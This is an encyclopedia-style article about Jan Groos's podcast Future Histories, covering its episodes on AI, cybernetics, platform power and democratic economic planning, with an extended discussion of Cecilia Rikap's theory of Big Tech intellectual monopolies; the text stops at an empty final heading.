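# Artificial intelligence and Big Tech power on Jan Groos's podcast Future Histories

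## Jan Groos and the Future Histories podcast

*Future Histories* is an interview podcast about alternatives to capitalism. Its host, the social researcher Jan Groos, talks with sociologists, economists, philosophers and activists, mostly in German and usually for more than an hour. The podcast has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since its first season in 2019, along with cybernetics, digital platforms, data and economic planning. Two questions connect these subjects: what power the largest technology companies (Big Tech, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple) gain from owning the computers and the data, and whether a society could use the same techniques to run its economy democratically.

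### Groos's research

Groos first trained as an artist. *Jan Groos*, an undated self-description on ZNetwork, lists fine arts studies at the Academy of Fine Arts Vienna, a recently finished doctorate on "Sociotechnical Imaginaries of Algorithmic Governance", and a research job at the Centre for Sociological Theory at Kiel University in northern Germany. The job was part of "Governing Algorithms – A Sociology of the Algorithmic Art of Governing", a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main public funder of research. By the time of the conference talk *Envisioning Alternative Governmentality* (2025), Groos was a lecturer at Kiel. No later public statement of the post has turned up, so it may have changed.

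Groos runs the podcast as part of this research. Several episodes from 2021 have the Kiel project's German name, "Das Regieren der Algorithmen", as a keyword, and Groos mentioned the project when introducing one guest, the technology critic Frederike Kaltheuner. Robert Seyfert, a sociology professor at Kiel, was a guest in April 2022. The title of Groos's 2021 article, "Distributed Planned Economies in the Age of their Technical Feasibility", gives a fair idea of his own position.

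### How the podcast works

Groos's *Future Histories* has appeared every second Sunday since 2019. By May 2026 it had reached 184 episodes and about 250 hours of audio, with a median episode length of an hour and a quarter. Some episodes are much longer, such as the December 2025 conversation with the sociologist Philipp Staab, which lasted two hours and forty minutes. The most recent count, on 25 October 2026, was 196 episodes, sixteen of them in the fourth season, which began that March.

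The podcast's stated aim is to widen our idea of the future. A separate feed, *Future Histories International*, carries only the English conversations. In November 2025 it had 47 episodes, a little over a quarter of the podcast's 175.

At irregular intervals, Groos records episodes before an audience under the label "Future Histories LIVE". One took place in January 2026 in the media theatre of Humboldt University in Berlin, with a research group, the Critical Data Lab. Another followed in June at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, during Berlin's annual night of open laboratories. Listeners help pay for the podcast through the membership site Patreon. A small firm, Metalepsis e.U., used to produce it, but the Future Histories LAB is listed as producer in the 2026 episodes.

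The first season of Groos's *Future Histories* had three themes: "Nach dem Menschen" ("after the human"), "Herrschaft 4.0" ("rule 4.0" or "domination 4.0") and "Homo Oeconomicus". "Herrschaft 4.0" plays on "Industrie 4.0", the German slogan for factories full of networked machines, and "Homo Oeconomicus" is the calculating, self-interested person of economics textbooks. The podcast's description still listed these themes after the second season had started. AI fits under any of the three, which may be why Groos never devoted a season to it.

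### Ideas that recur in the interviews

The title of Groos's doctorate combines the terms "algorithmic governance" and "sociotechnical imaginary". Algorithmic governance is the use of data and automated calculation to steer people or organisations. Predictive policing is one example. The notes to a 2021 episode link to an evaluation of PRECOBS, a predictive policing program that police tested in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a desirable future that is tied to a technology and guides action now. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The two countries had much the same reactors, but American officials pictured the state containing a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials pictured nuclear power building up the nation.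 The countries' policies also differed.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault developed the concept of governmentality in lectures in the late 1970s. It covers the ways of thinking and the techniques people use to govern the conduct of others, in families, firms and clinics as well as in the state. Much of this governing works without orders. A fitness band, for example, counts steps, compares them with a target and sends a reminder, and an insurer may add a discount. Anna-Verena Nosthoff and Felix Maschewski, who had written a book on such devices, discussed this subtle seduction on Future Histories (2020).

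Foucault remarked in 1979 that socialism had no art of government of its own and would have to invent one. Groos calls his attempt to do so "alternative governmentality". The 2025 talk proposes it as a framework for imagining and building societies after capitalism, with "a positive notion of governmentality beyond neoliberalism". Many interviews on Future Histories discuss the theme, including one with the sociologist Silke van Dyk in December 2024, and the podcast has a short video explaining the term. The project is difficult because Foucault's concept was mainly a tool for analysing power. Anyone who uses it to design institutions has to defend some ways of steering people as legitimate and explain who may correct the people doing the steering.

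Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations steer themselves through information and feedback. According to Braggoscope's *Cybernetics* (2026), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener first defined the field in 1948, and its name draws on an Ancient Greek word for the person at the helm of a ship. A thermostat, the standard example, measures the temperature, compares it with the target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. This loop interests political theorists because it works without information about why the room is cold. If a government or a company can steer people by measuring and adjusting, it may not need to understand or persuade them. The loop also doesn't determine who sets the target.

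Democratic economic planning is one answer to that last problem. It means deciding democratically what an economy produces and invests in, instead of leaving this to markets and private owners. Its supporters mostly reject the Soviet model, in which ministries handed targets down to factories. They disagree about how much planning should happen locally and whether any markets should remain. Groos takes part in this debate as well as interviewing others about it, and he edited the collection *Creative Construction* (2025) on the subject with Christoph Sorg.

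### The socialist calculation debate

The oldest objection to planning is that it cannot work, even if it is democratic. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises made this argument in 1920, partly against Otto Neurath, a philosopher and economist who wanted to plan in physical quantities without money. For example, a planner might have to choose between a dam that needs more concrete and a coal plant that needs more miners to produce electricity. Comparing them requires a common unit, and Mises argued that only market prices could provide one. These prices arise when owners buy and sell machines, land and materials. Public ownership ends that trade, so the planner has no prices with which to compare the two options.

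Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set provisional prices itself. The board would raise the price of a good that ran short and lower the price of one that piled up, much as a market does.

Friedrich Hayek then shifted the argument to the kind of knowledge an economy depends on. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which Groos links in the notes to several planning episodes, argues that most of this knowledge is not scientific but concerns particular circumstances, such as a shipper knowing of a half-empty vessel or a foreman knowing which machine is about to fail. No single person has all of it, and much of it would be out of date before a central office could collect it. In Hayek's example, a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, so tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers everywhere use less of it or switch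 to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know what happened, because they can learn from the price alone that tin is now worth saving. For Hayek, the economic problem is how to use knowledge that nobody holds as a whole, and prices are a way to do this with little effort.

Critics of planning, Hayek among them, had also argued in the 1930s that a board would face more equations than anyone could solve. Computers made such calculations more feasible, as an economy with two goods can illustrate. Making a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. People want 100 units of steel and 50 of electricity for final use. Making those takes a further 5 units of steel and 20 of electricity. Making these additional units takes 2 more of steel and 1 of electricity, and so on in shrinking rounds, until the totals settle at about 107.1 units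 of steel and 71.4 of electricity. A real economy has millions of goods, but most need only a few direct inputs, so a computer can run through the same rounds. Lange wrote in the 1960s that an electronic computer would solve the equations in less than a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell built a detailed model of computer planning on the same idea in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), which Groos's show notes also link to.

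This answers the objection about equations fairly well, but it is a much weaker answer to Hayek's main point, because the calculation takes the figures 0.2 and 0.1 as given. Those figures change whenever an engineer finds a better process, and the engineer needs a reason to look for one and to report it honestly. The Hungarian economist János Kornai, whom Groos also cites, described how firms that expect the state to cover their losses have little reason to economise, a problem that faster computers do not solve.

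The newer argument for planning is therefore about data. Barcode scanners, sensors and online platforms now record stocks, deliveries and purchases as they happen, which is at least part of the dispersed knowledge that Hayek thought no central planner could gather. Part of it remains out of reach, because sales records show what people bought from the goods on offer at the prices of the time, but little about what they would have wanted otherwise or what an untried product would be worth. Big Tech companies hold most of these records, which is why the calculation debate keeps overlapping with the debate about their power. The keywords for Future Histories' *S01E44*, a conversation with the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, include "BigData", "SurveillanceCapitalism" and "SocialistCalculation".

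Advocates of economic planning get a lot of airtime on Future Histories. Between mid-April and mid-June 2022, four of its five episodes presented proposals for a planned economy.

### The episodes on AI

Groos publishes each recording with show notes that contain a short description, keywords, and links to the guest's work and to things mentioned. Since at least April 2022 the notes have invited listeners to help with transcripts, but no finished transcript of the episodes below has been found. The notes are good evidence of an episode's subject and the reading behind it, but poor evidence of who argued what or where Groos disagreed. The notes from August 2026, for instance, include a link for a quotation from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on AI's destructive power. The quotation probably came up in the conversation, but the link doesn't show who raised it or why. A guest's publications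 are the best guide to their arguments, though the guest may have put things differently on the podcast.

In the selection below, an episode counts as being about AI if AI is a main subject of its title or description. The others touch on AI through a related topic or a keyword. Holly Jean Buck's episode is borderline because its description concerns fossil fuels, development and managing decline, but it has the keyword "AI" and its notes link to news of the AI company Anthropic's stock market flotation. Moira Weigel's episode, *S01E42*, is about Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. Where the table gives only a year, it is inferred from the podcast's fortnightly schedule and the dates of neighbouring episodes.

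| Episode | Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About AI** | | | |
| S01E05 | 2019 | Marlies Wirth, Paul Feigelfeld | Artificial intelligence |
| S01E21 | 2020 | Florian Butollo | Industry 4.0, AI and productivity |
| S02E02 | 2021 | Frederike Kaltheuner | Datafication and "A.I. snake oil" |
| Season 2 | 2021 | Jutta Weber | AI, machine learning and data-based warfare |
| S03E34 | March 2025 | Cecilia Rikap | Intellectual monopoly and corporate power in the age of AI |
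| **Touching on AI** | | | |
| S01E01 | 2019 | Benjamin Seibel | Political cybernetics |
| S01E04 | 2019 | Felix Stalder | Power exercised through algorithms |
| S01E22 | 23 February 2020 | Anna-Verena Nosthoff, Felix Maschewski | Smart devices and social control |
| S01E31–32 | 2020 | Daniel E. Saros | Digital socialism |
| S01E42 | around late 2020 | Moira Weigel | Palantir and tech-nationalism |
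| S01E44 | around late 2020 | Benjamin Bratton | Platforms and planning |
| S01E55 | 2021 | Michael Seemann | The power of platforms |
| S02E04 | 2021 | Vincent August | Technological government |
| S02E17 | 3 April 2022 | Robert Seyfert | Algorithms in social life |
| S02E20 | 15 May 2022 | Trebor Scholz | Platform cooperatives |
| S02E23 | 26 June 2022 | Nina Scholz | Weak points of Google, Amazon and others |
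| S02E46 | 14 May 2023 | Christian Fuchs | Digital capitalism |
| S03E50–51 | 26 October and 9 November 2025 | Aaron Benanav | An economy with several goals |
| S03E58 | recorded 26 January 2026 | Anna-Verena Nosthoff | Cybernetics, digital government and platforms |
| S04E12 | 30 August 2026 | Sascha Dickel, Marc Mölders | Futures of society |
| S04E15 | 11 October 2026 | Holly Jean Buck | Emerging technologies and managing decline |

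## Episodes of 2019 to 2024 on cybernetics, platforms and planning

### From measuring behaviour to steering it

The first episode of Future Histories was about political cybernetics. Its guest, Benjamin Seibel, had written *Cybernetic Government* (2016), a history of how information technology changed ideas about governing between 1943 and 1970. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short paper that defined purpose by feedback. By this definition, anything that keeps correcting its course towards a goal acts purposefully, whether it is a torpedo homing in on a ship or a person reaching for a glass. Political scientists took up the idea, including Karl Deutsch, who proposed in *The Nerves of Government* (1963) treating government less as a problem of power and more as one of steering.

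The sociologist Simon Schaupp, a guest around the end of 2019, connected cybernetics with radical democracy. The connection is feedback, which lets a group adjust its own work without a boss giving orders. But in his studies of factories and delivery services, Schaupp describes employers using feedback in much the same way, by giving a team a target and live figures and leaving it to organise itself. The difference between this and democratic control is whether the team can change the target. Groos later drew on this conversation to argue that democratic participation could bring scattered, often unspoken knowledge into a planned economy.

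The wearables episode of February 2020 followed Nosthoff and Maschewski's book *Die Gesellschaft der Wearables* (2019) and dealt with the commercial use of feedback. A fitness band records behaviour, and the company uses the record to change that behaviour. Sensors measure things such as steps, pulse and hours of sleep. The company pools the data of many wearers, so it can tell what is usual for someone of a given age and predict who will soon stop exercising. It sets a target, or lets an insurer or employer set one, and then tries to move the wearer towards it, perhaps with a badge, a message at six in the evening or a ranking among colleagues. The band records what the wearer does next, and the company uses this data to keep the methods that worked and improve its later attempts.

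Future Histories' reading list for the episode includes *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community that shapes conduct through rewards. It also links to a talk by Alex Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "social network incentives". When someone walks more, for example, such an incentive pays their friends instead of them, so the pressure comes from people they don't want to disappoint.

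Two other items on the list show why it matters where the data goes. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* used Fitbit data to improve estimates of flu in American states, and Singapore's public health programme arranged for Fitbit to supply trackers to residents. The flu estimates need only pooled data, and nobody has to send a score or a reward back to the wearer. A programme that coaches individuals needs each person's own record, and whoever holds that record gains some influence over the person. It is uncertain how much, since many people stop wearing their bands and companies that sell behavioural steering have an interest in exaggerating how well it works.

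### Philipp Staab on companies that own markets

In spring 2020 Groos interviewed Philipp Staab about power over sellers and workers. The episode was based on Staab's book *Digitaler Kapitalismus*, published in late 2019, which he looks back on in a later text of the same title (Staab 2022). The book's subtitle refers to an "economy of non-scarcity". Once someone has written an app or recorded a song, another copy costs almost nothing, so open competition would push the price towards zero. Staab argues that the leading platforms make money by controlling access to such goods. They own the markets on which others have to sell, which he calls "proprietary markets".

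Apple's App Store is a good example. App developers have long had to go through Apple to reach iPhone owners. Apple sees the sales, decides which apps to admit, takes a commission and sets standards for them. These powers correspond to the four kinds of control that Staab lists in his lecture slides: over information, access, price and performance. Staab also applies all four to the workplace. Employers gain information by tracking workers, control access to jobs through ratings, influence pay through scores, and control performance by knowing more than the workers do. He lists exclusion, lower wages and more intense work as the results.

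Critics replied that little of this was new. Companies have long made plentiful things scarce, such as by selling bottled water to people with a working tap, and brokers have always earned their living by bringing buyers and sellers together. Staab (2022), in *Aspektkapitalismen*, accepts both points and answers that the book had described things in much the same way. The thesis is therefore about the extent of control, and on this it is fairly convincing. An ordinary broker doesn't see every transaction, write the rules for all the sellers and also compete with them. But the thesis fits app stores and Amazon's marketplace much better than it fits cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for the same customers. Ownership of a market also depends on the law. Since 2024, European Union rules have required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones.

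### Palantir and "synthetic catallaxies"

*Moira Weigel on Palantir, Tech-Nationalism & Aggression in the Life-World* (Weigel and Groos, 2020) started from the doctoral dissertation of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, which Future Histories calls "a surprisingly revealing document". In the dissertation, written in German in Frankfurt, Karp examines aggression in everyday language. He argues that jargon lets people express hostility while appearing to respect social norms, and that sharing the jargon binds them together. One can see a link to Palantir's business, since both the theory and the software are used to find patterns in people's words and actions that those people may not notice.

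Palantir also represents a second way data becomes power. A fitness band is meant to change what its wearer does, but the wearer can ignore a reminder to walk. With a police database, an officer uses the analysis to decide whom to investigate. The people in the database usually never see the analysis, and they can't ignore the result.

According to a review on the teaching site Exploring Economics, Weigel told Groos that the growth of cloud computing tends to move technology companies towards conservative or reactionary positions. A plausible reason is that cloud providers depend on large contracts with governments and corporations, whereas a social network depends more on the goodwill of its users. Weigel also saw tech workers' political organising as partly a response to this shift.

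Groos recorded the conversation with Benjamin Bratton in front of computational arts students at Goldsmiths in London, and Future Histories (2020) released the first part on 27 December. Its title uses the phrase "synthetic catallaxies". Hayek took "catallaxy" from a Greek verb for exchanging because he found the word "economy" misleading. A household or a firm has an economy in the strict sense, because someone ranks its aims and divides its resources between them. A market has no common ranking of aims. Its order, which Hayek called a catallaxy, comes from many people with their own aims adjusting to one another. The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends* quotes a comparison with an English garden, where the gardener lays out the beds but doesn't direct how the plants grow within them.

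A "synthetic" catallaxy is presumably a designed order of this kind. Bratton's book *The Stack* (2016) similarly describes platforms as systems whose owners set the conditions for taking part but leave open what participants do with one another. If that is right, a central plan and a free market are not the only options, and the main question is who writes the platform's rules. Groos later used another phrase from the episode's title, "platform of platforms", for the catalogue at the centre of the planning model he favours.

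### Groos's proposal for distributed planning

In *Distributed Planned Economies in the Age of their Technical Feasibility*, Groos (2021) looks for an economy with neither a central plan nor markets. He rejects the central plan of Cockshott and Cottrell because it assumes that tables of inputs and outputs can express everything essential about an economy. He also rejects market socialism because cooperatives that compete with one another would still face pressure to grow and accumulate. Instead, he builds on the work of the American economist Daniel Saros, whom he had interviewed for two episodes in 2020.

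The feasibility in the article's title is modest. Groos thinks existing technology could register what people want before anyone produces it, and direct resources to the producers who offer to make it. He doesn't think a computer could calculate the best plan for an economy.

In Saros's model this happens on an online platform, the General Catalog, which lists every available good and service. People search it, put what they want into a personal profile and rank the items by importance. Food and housing can go to the top automatically. When registration closes, the system turns the rankings into production points. A high ranking brings more points to the workers' council that offered the good, and these points give the council access to machines, materials and labour. The council decides how to produce. If it disappoints people, they read the reviews and rank its goods lower in the next round.

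Workers receive credits for their labour. They can't transfer these credits, which expire once spent, so the credits can't build up into capital. A council can't raise its own pay or sell its equipment. The basic income varies slightly with the popularity of the job, and people get bonuses for long service, for restrained consumption and for consuming roughly what they said they would. They can still make unplanned purchases, but these cost more. Saros wants to separate credits from work in a later phase, once people are used to the system.

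Users, workers and voters thus share control. Users rank goods, workers run production, and "councils of scientists" draft limits on emissions and resource use, which the public votes on. Groos leaves open how the scientists' influence could be checked, and criticises Saros for largely ignoring privacy. That is a serious gap in a system that holds a ranked list of everyone's needs. He also compares the bonuses to nudging, which means arranging choices so that people tend towards the option an expert thinks best for them. This casts the economist as an engineer who knows better than everyone else. Groos adds that rankings suit education, health and care badly, because public goods are more than the sum of individual preferences.

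Groos cites the critic Jasper Bernes, who wrote that planners cannot avoid deciding which preferences to favour, and replies that Saros's catalogue registers preferences directly. But he also overlooks that somebody still has to choose how to convert ranks into points, and the article gives no formula. Suppose 100 people rank ten goods. Thirty put a hearing aid first and seventy put it last, while all 100 put a coffee machine fifth. If first place earns ten points, second nine and so on down to one, the hearing aid gets 370 points and the coffee machine 600. If first place earns one point, second a half, third a third and so on, the hearing aid gets 37 and the coffee machine 20. Because the formula can reverse the result, whoever sets it holds a good part of the power that Groos wanted to remove from the centre.

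### Tacit knowledge and incentives

Faster computers don't answer Hayek's objection about dispersed knowledge. *Algorithmic Central Planning* (Pałka, 2020) quotes his remark that if we had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", and *Economic Flaws in Computerized Socialism* (Kane, 2017) concludes that appeals to better technology "simply miss the point" of the Austrian critique. The same applies to AI, which *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) describes as closely related to computerised planning because both use optimisation, game theory and machine learning.

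Some of the dispersed knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it fully into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the readings change. Such knowledge is hard to enter in a database of any size. Kornai raised the separate problem of incentives.

Some socialists share these doubts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a market socialist, shows in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that a central plan would need complete and accurate figures for all resources and for every way of turning them into goods, in categories so fine that everything within a category was interchangeable. His *Planned Economies* (2021) names two basic difficulties, scaling up and deciding on objectives. Even a defence of planning published by MR Online treats computation as solving only a "static" problem.

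The planners' best reply is to leave tacit knowledge with the people who have it. In Saros's model, a nurse never has to explain to a planning office how she recognises a deteriorating patient, because she and her colleagues decide how to run their own work. Groos therefore thinks the usual criticism applies to central plans but not to the distributed version. An essay in Logic Mag adds that computers can run protocols as well as algorithms. An algorithm calculates a result, while a protocol structures how people reach a decision, so their practical knowledge and values can enter the plan as they decide.

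This is a good answer for knowledge within a workplace. It is weaker when two councils want the same scarce steel, because the points then have to reflect what each would achieve with it, which is hard to judge from ranked wishes. New products are harder still. Groos argues that anyone can post an idea in the catalogue and receive resources if people want it. But people have to rank the product before they have used it, and inventors would gain little from being right, since their pay doesn't depend on success. The bonus for accurate forecasts even penalises people for changing their minds.

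Groos is aware of the incentive problem. He has written that a planned economy based on altruism alone would be exhausting and short-lived, and that cooperation must usually also be the sensible choice for each individual. He expects the necessary habits to grow out of cooperative practices that people take up now, an idea he draws from the philosopher Eva von Redecker. The economic case for the model still depends on experience that nobody yet has at close to the required scale.

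### Later episodes on power and discovery

In June 2022 Groos and the journalist Nina Scholz discussed how to win change from the companies now. The title of Scholz's German book translates as *The Sore Points of Google, Amazon, Deutsche Wohnen & Co.* Deutsche Wohnen is a large Berlin landlord. The show notes link to material on strikes at Amazon's warehouse in Bad Hersfeld, a strike at university hospitals in western Germany, and the American organiser Jane McAlevey, who taught that campaigns should win over a majority of the workforce instead of relying on committed activists.

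These cases suggest that a company is vulnerable where it can't move its work. Amazon workers in Bad Hersfeld had been striking on and off since 2013 without getting the collective agreement they wanted, partly because Amazon could send orders through other warehouses. A hospital can't move most of its patients elsewhere. The hospital staff won an agreement on workloads after 77 days, according to links in Future Histories' *Silvia Habekost zu Pflege und Kampf* (2025). Google's weak point in Berlin was a building. It gave up its plan for a start-up campus in Kreuzberg in 2018 after neighbours protested. The campaign succeeded, but it barely affected Google's business. According to Staab's slides, another obstacle is that the opposing sides in digital capitalism are hard to tell apart. A warehouse worker, for example, may also be a customer who likes cheap deliveries.

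In autumn 2022 Future Histories returned to cybernetics with the political theorist Thomas Swann, who combines anarchism with the work of Stafford Beer. Beer was the British management theorist behind Cybersyn, an early-1970s project to connect Chile's state factories by telex. In Beer's model of an organisation, some units do the work, and others coordinate them, watch the surroundings and set general policy. Swann's *Anarchist Cybernetics* (2020) treats these as levels of decision rather than ranks of people, so the model need not be a hierarchy, although it looks like one. The same people can set the strategy in a general assembly in the morning and carry it out in small groups in the afternoon. The scheme works more easily in a movement whose members can meet than in a national economy.

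Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, challenged Hayek more directly in April 2023. Hayek also valued competition as a way to discover things that nobody yet knows, such as a cheaper process or an unmet wish. According to the description of the Future Histories episode *Evgeny Morozov on Discovery Beyond Competition* (2023), many other discovery procedures are superior to market competition and deserve support. In Groos's summary, Morozov's 2019 essay on the calculation debate proposes solidarity as one such procedure and gives the example of hackathons, events at which programmers solve problems together. The essay also calls for public ownership of the "means of feedback production", the systems that match people who have a problem with people who can solve it.

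An essay in Arts of the Working Class gives a better example, Wikipedia, which is useful and innovative, and shows that discovery doesn't always need a market because competition did not produce it. But Wikipedia works under favourable conditions. Readers can copy an article for free, bad edits are easy to undo, and volunteers never have to allocate scarce goods, such as steel that both a railway and a hospital need. Morozov's case is strong for software and knowledge, where sharing takes few resources, but much weaker for investment in scarce physical goods.

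Groos set out his idea of a "free planned economy" in the last episode of the second season. Later, in October 2024, the British economic commentator Grace Blakeley discussed capitalist planning and its alternatives. Her book *Vulture Capitalism* (2024) argues that large corporations, banks and states already plan much of the economy for their own benefit. Supporters of planning often cite Walmart and Amazon as proof that an organisation can coordinate production on a vast scale without an internal market. The comparison holds for logistics, but Walmart buys its goods at market prices and can check its plans against its profits. Mises said a socialist planner would lack both market prices and profits.

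Blakeley's alternatives include a 1976 case from Lucas Aerospace in Britain. Faced with job cuts, shop stewards asked the workforce what it could make with its existing skills and machines. Without a platform or a government plan, they drew up proposals for about 150 products, including heat pumps and medical equipment. Management rejected the plan.

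## Cecilia Rikap on corporate power in the age of AI, March 2025

Future Histories' most direct episode on AI and Big Tech is Groos's hour-long conversation with the economist Cecilia Rikap, head of research at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. Blakeley had argued that large corporations already plan much of the economy. Rikap adds an account of how a company can plan the work of companies it doesn't own.

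Groos recorded the conversation with Rikap before an audience at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation in Berlin on 5 March 2025, and Future Histories released it on 16 March as S03E34. Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's event announcement, *Monopoly of the Tech Giants* (2025), stated that the two would discuss how technology companies take "knowledge rents" from smaller companies, universities and government laboratories. The show notes also link to material on "demand sensing" (forecasting sales from live data), job cuts at American government agencies, and Lina Khan, who led a US competition authority under President Biden. This episode has no transcript either, so the argument below follows Rikap's publications, several of which the notes cite.

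### Planning without owning

Rikap calls the companies intellectual monopolies, meaning that each has lasting control over knowledge and data that others helped to produce and need to use. Economists used to expect an innovator to earn extra profit only until rivals copied the invention. In *Capitalism as Usual?*, Rikap (2023) argues that the leading companies have made this temporary advantage permanent.

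The process begins with collaborative research. Between 2012 and 2021 Microsoft's staff published 15,170 scientific papers and wrote 88 per cent of them with people from 4,516 outside organisations. But Microsoft shared ownership of only 518 of its 35,233 patents, about 1.5 per cent. Rikap divides the share of co-written papers by the share of co-owned patents to get a "knowledge appropriation indicator" of about 60.

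The gap is striking, but the indicator is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Rikap doesn't trace which papers led to which patents, and anyone can still use what the papers contain. Companies also avoid joint patents because in the United States each co-owner can normally license the patent without asking the other. To show that Microsoft takes more than usual, one would want to compare its ratio with those of ordinary research-heavy companies.

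Next, the company makes the knowledge exclusive through patents, secret code and data nobody else can access. Even open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, can help the company do this. In 2018 about 19,000 people contributed to Microsoft's open code editor, and only 7,700 of them were registered Microsoft employees. In Rikap's view, Microsoft gets free work on one open component while keeping the larger products closed, and developers get used to its tools.

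Rikap also thinks AI makes the lead self-reinforcing, because algorithms improve as they process more data. This is too simple for today's language models, which learn from use only if the provider collects the exchanges and trains on them. The big cloud companies generally promise business customers not to do that without permission. The argument works better for a search engine, whose owner sees what people click on.

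The company then rents out access through its cloud. In Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report from May 2024, Rikap explains that customers like this because they don't have to buy servers, and they pay only for the storage and processing they use. They can also rent software, data and ready-made AI models. Serving one more customer with the same software costs the provider very little, so Rikap treats most of the price as rent, meaning income from controlling access. The customer never sees the code and so learns little from using it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in that order, hold about 65 per cent of the cloud market.

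Finally, control over knowledge gives a company control over production. Rikap compares this to franchising, in which a hotel chain can dictate the rooms, methods and prices of hotels it doesn't own. Apple is the clearest case. Each supplier knows its own step, and only Apple knows how all the steps fit together. Apple invested in preparing the Chinese manufacturer Luxshare to assemble premium iPhones, and within months Luxshare was delivering last-minute orders. Rikap's *From GVC to corporate production and innovation systems* cites Foxconn employees who described Apple monitoring production and delivery times at their factories.

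This also bears on the calculation debate. The political scientist James C. Scott argued that state planning failed because planners simplified away essential local knowledge. Rikap answers that Big Tech's algorithms learn from data about individual people and organisations, so these companies can plan on a vast scale without simplifying in this way. She probably overestimates the algorithms, which can't record the tacit knowledge of Luxshare's engineers.

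### A start-up that rents everything

Suppose a start-up sells software that tells small grocers how much bread and milk to order. A cloud company gives the start-up free credits that can be spent only on that company's cloud. The start-up uses the cloud company's AI model to make forecasts, its cloud to store the grocers' sales records and its marketplace to find customers.

In this made-up case, each grocer pays €100 a month. Of that, €30 goes on processing and the AI model, €5 on the marketplace's commission and €55 on staff and everything else, which leaves €10 of profit. If the cloud company raises its €30 charge by a third, the profit is gone. The start-up could move, but it would have to rewrite software, transfer the records and find customers some other way. If all that costs more than the €10 per grocer it would save, the start-up stays and pays the higher charge.

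The cloud company can also see how fast the start-up's use of processing is growing. It may invest in the start-up, offer a rival product or change the marketplace's rules. Rikap calls such start-ups "endless rent payers". By January 2023 Amazon's cloud marketplace had 6,783 registered partners, and 2,374 companies offered only one service there.

It is less clear that anyone plans the start-up's work. The cloud company sets prices and technical rules, but the start-up decides what to build and which grocers to approach. Luxshare has much less freedom, because Apple specifies the product and places the orders. Rikap uses "planning" for both relationships, which makes the cloud companies sound more like a planning ministry than they are. They do have a lot of power over the terms on which others work, and they gain more once a customer has built on their systems.

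### Workers and states

Rikap expects this pressure to reach workers through their employers. A supplier that can't negotiate with Apple may try to restore its profit by pushing its workers harder, and Rikap gives electronics sweatshops as an example. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps are in a similar position because they depend on Big Tech's infrastructure.

Large employers use the same technology to manage their staff. In a summary for OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, Rikap names Walmart, Nike and McDonald's among the companies that run AI on Big Tech clouds to manage workers and plan supply chains. This extends Staab's account of platforms to employers that aren't platforms. But Walmart can still choose the targets when it rents the software, and it would probably want to monitor its workers whoever supplied the tools, so a union that wants a slower pace of work still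 has to win it from Walmart.

States become dependent in a similar way when they move their records and services to the cloud. Rikap thinks only the United States and China deal with the companies on more equal terms. As an example of this dependence, Rikap (2025) writes in *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty* that the International Criminal Court's work stopped completely after Microsoft closed the court's account at the American government's request. That seems overstated, since the dispute concerned the chief prosecutor's email and Microsoft denied having suspended its services to the court.

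Even the milder version should worry a government that keeps its files with an American company. But it also complicates Rikap's theory, because in this story the American state gives the orders.

### The evidence in *The Rulers*

Rikap makes this case at book length in *The Rulers* (2026). According to Rikap's abstract for a University of Oslo seminar, the research combines 112 interviews at the world's largest firms with data on venture capital, acquisitions, open source, AI conference presentations and patents. Rikap concludes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control the network of organisations that develop AI and the cloud.

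The venture capital data in the earlier Common Wealth report show how difficult it is to infer control from a network. In 2023 the three companies provided about $18 billion, or two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised. If that $18 billion includes all of Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI, more than half of it went to one company, so the figure reflects a few very large deals more than the funding of a typical start-up. Rikap also counted how many companies each investor funded between ChatGPT's release and February 2024. Google ranked third and Microsoft tenth.

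Every group of start-ups outside healthcare had at least one technology giant among its frequent investors, and Rikap infers that the giants control most AI start-ups. An investor may get early information and some influence over research, but control depends on its voting rights, its contracts and how badly the start-up needs more funding. A count of investments doesn't measure any of these.

The other data have similar limits. Patents record legal ownership but miss what companies keep secret, which in AI is a great deal. Conference papers show who works with whom, but not who chose the topic. Acquisition records don't show what a start-up would have become on its own, and a list of contributors to open-source software doesn't show who decides its direction.

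Interviews can fill some of these gaps, since a manager can explain why their company stayed with a cloud provider it wanted to leave. They can't show how common that is, particularly among the smaller firms outside Rikap's sample.

Taken together, this is good evidence that the three companies are at the centre of AI development. Rikap also makes the stronger claim that they are "capable of controlling nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI", which Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) quotes and calls bold. The best support for that would be cases where a cloud company overrode its customers' plans, or raised prices once they could no longer leave. Tim Christiaens's favourable review, *Big Tech and the rise of intellectual monopolies*, compares Big Tech with the Marvel films, which are separate stories that all belong to Disney. The comparison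 shows the problem with Rikap's claim, because Disney owns Marvel, whereas her theory is about companies that Big Tech doesn't own.

### A public digital stack

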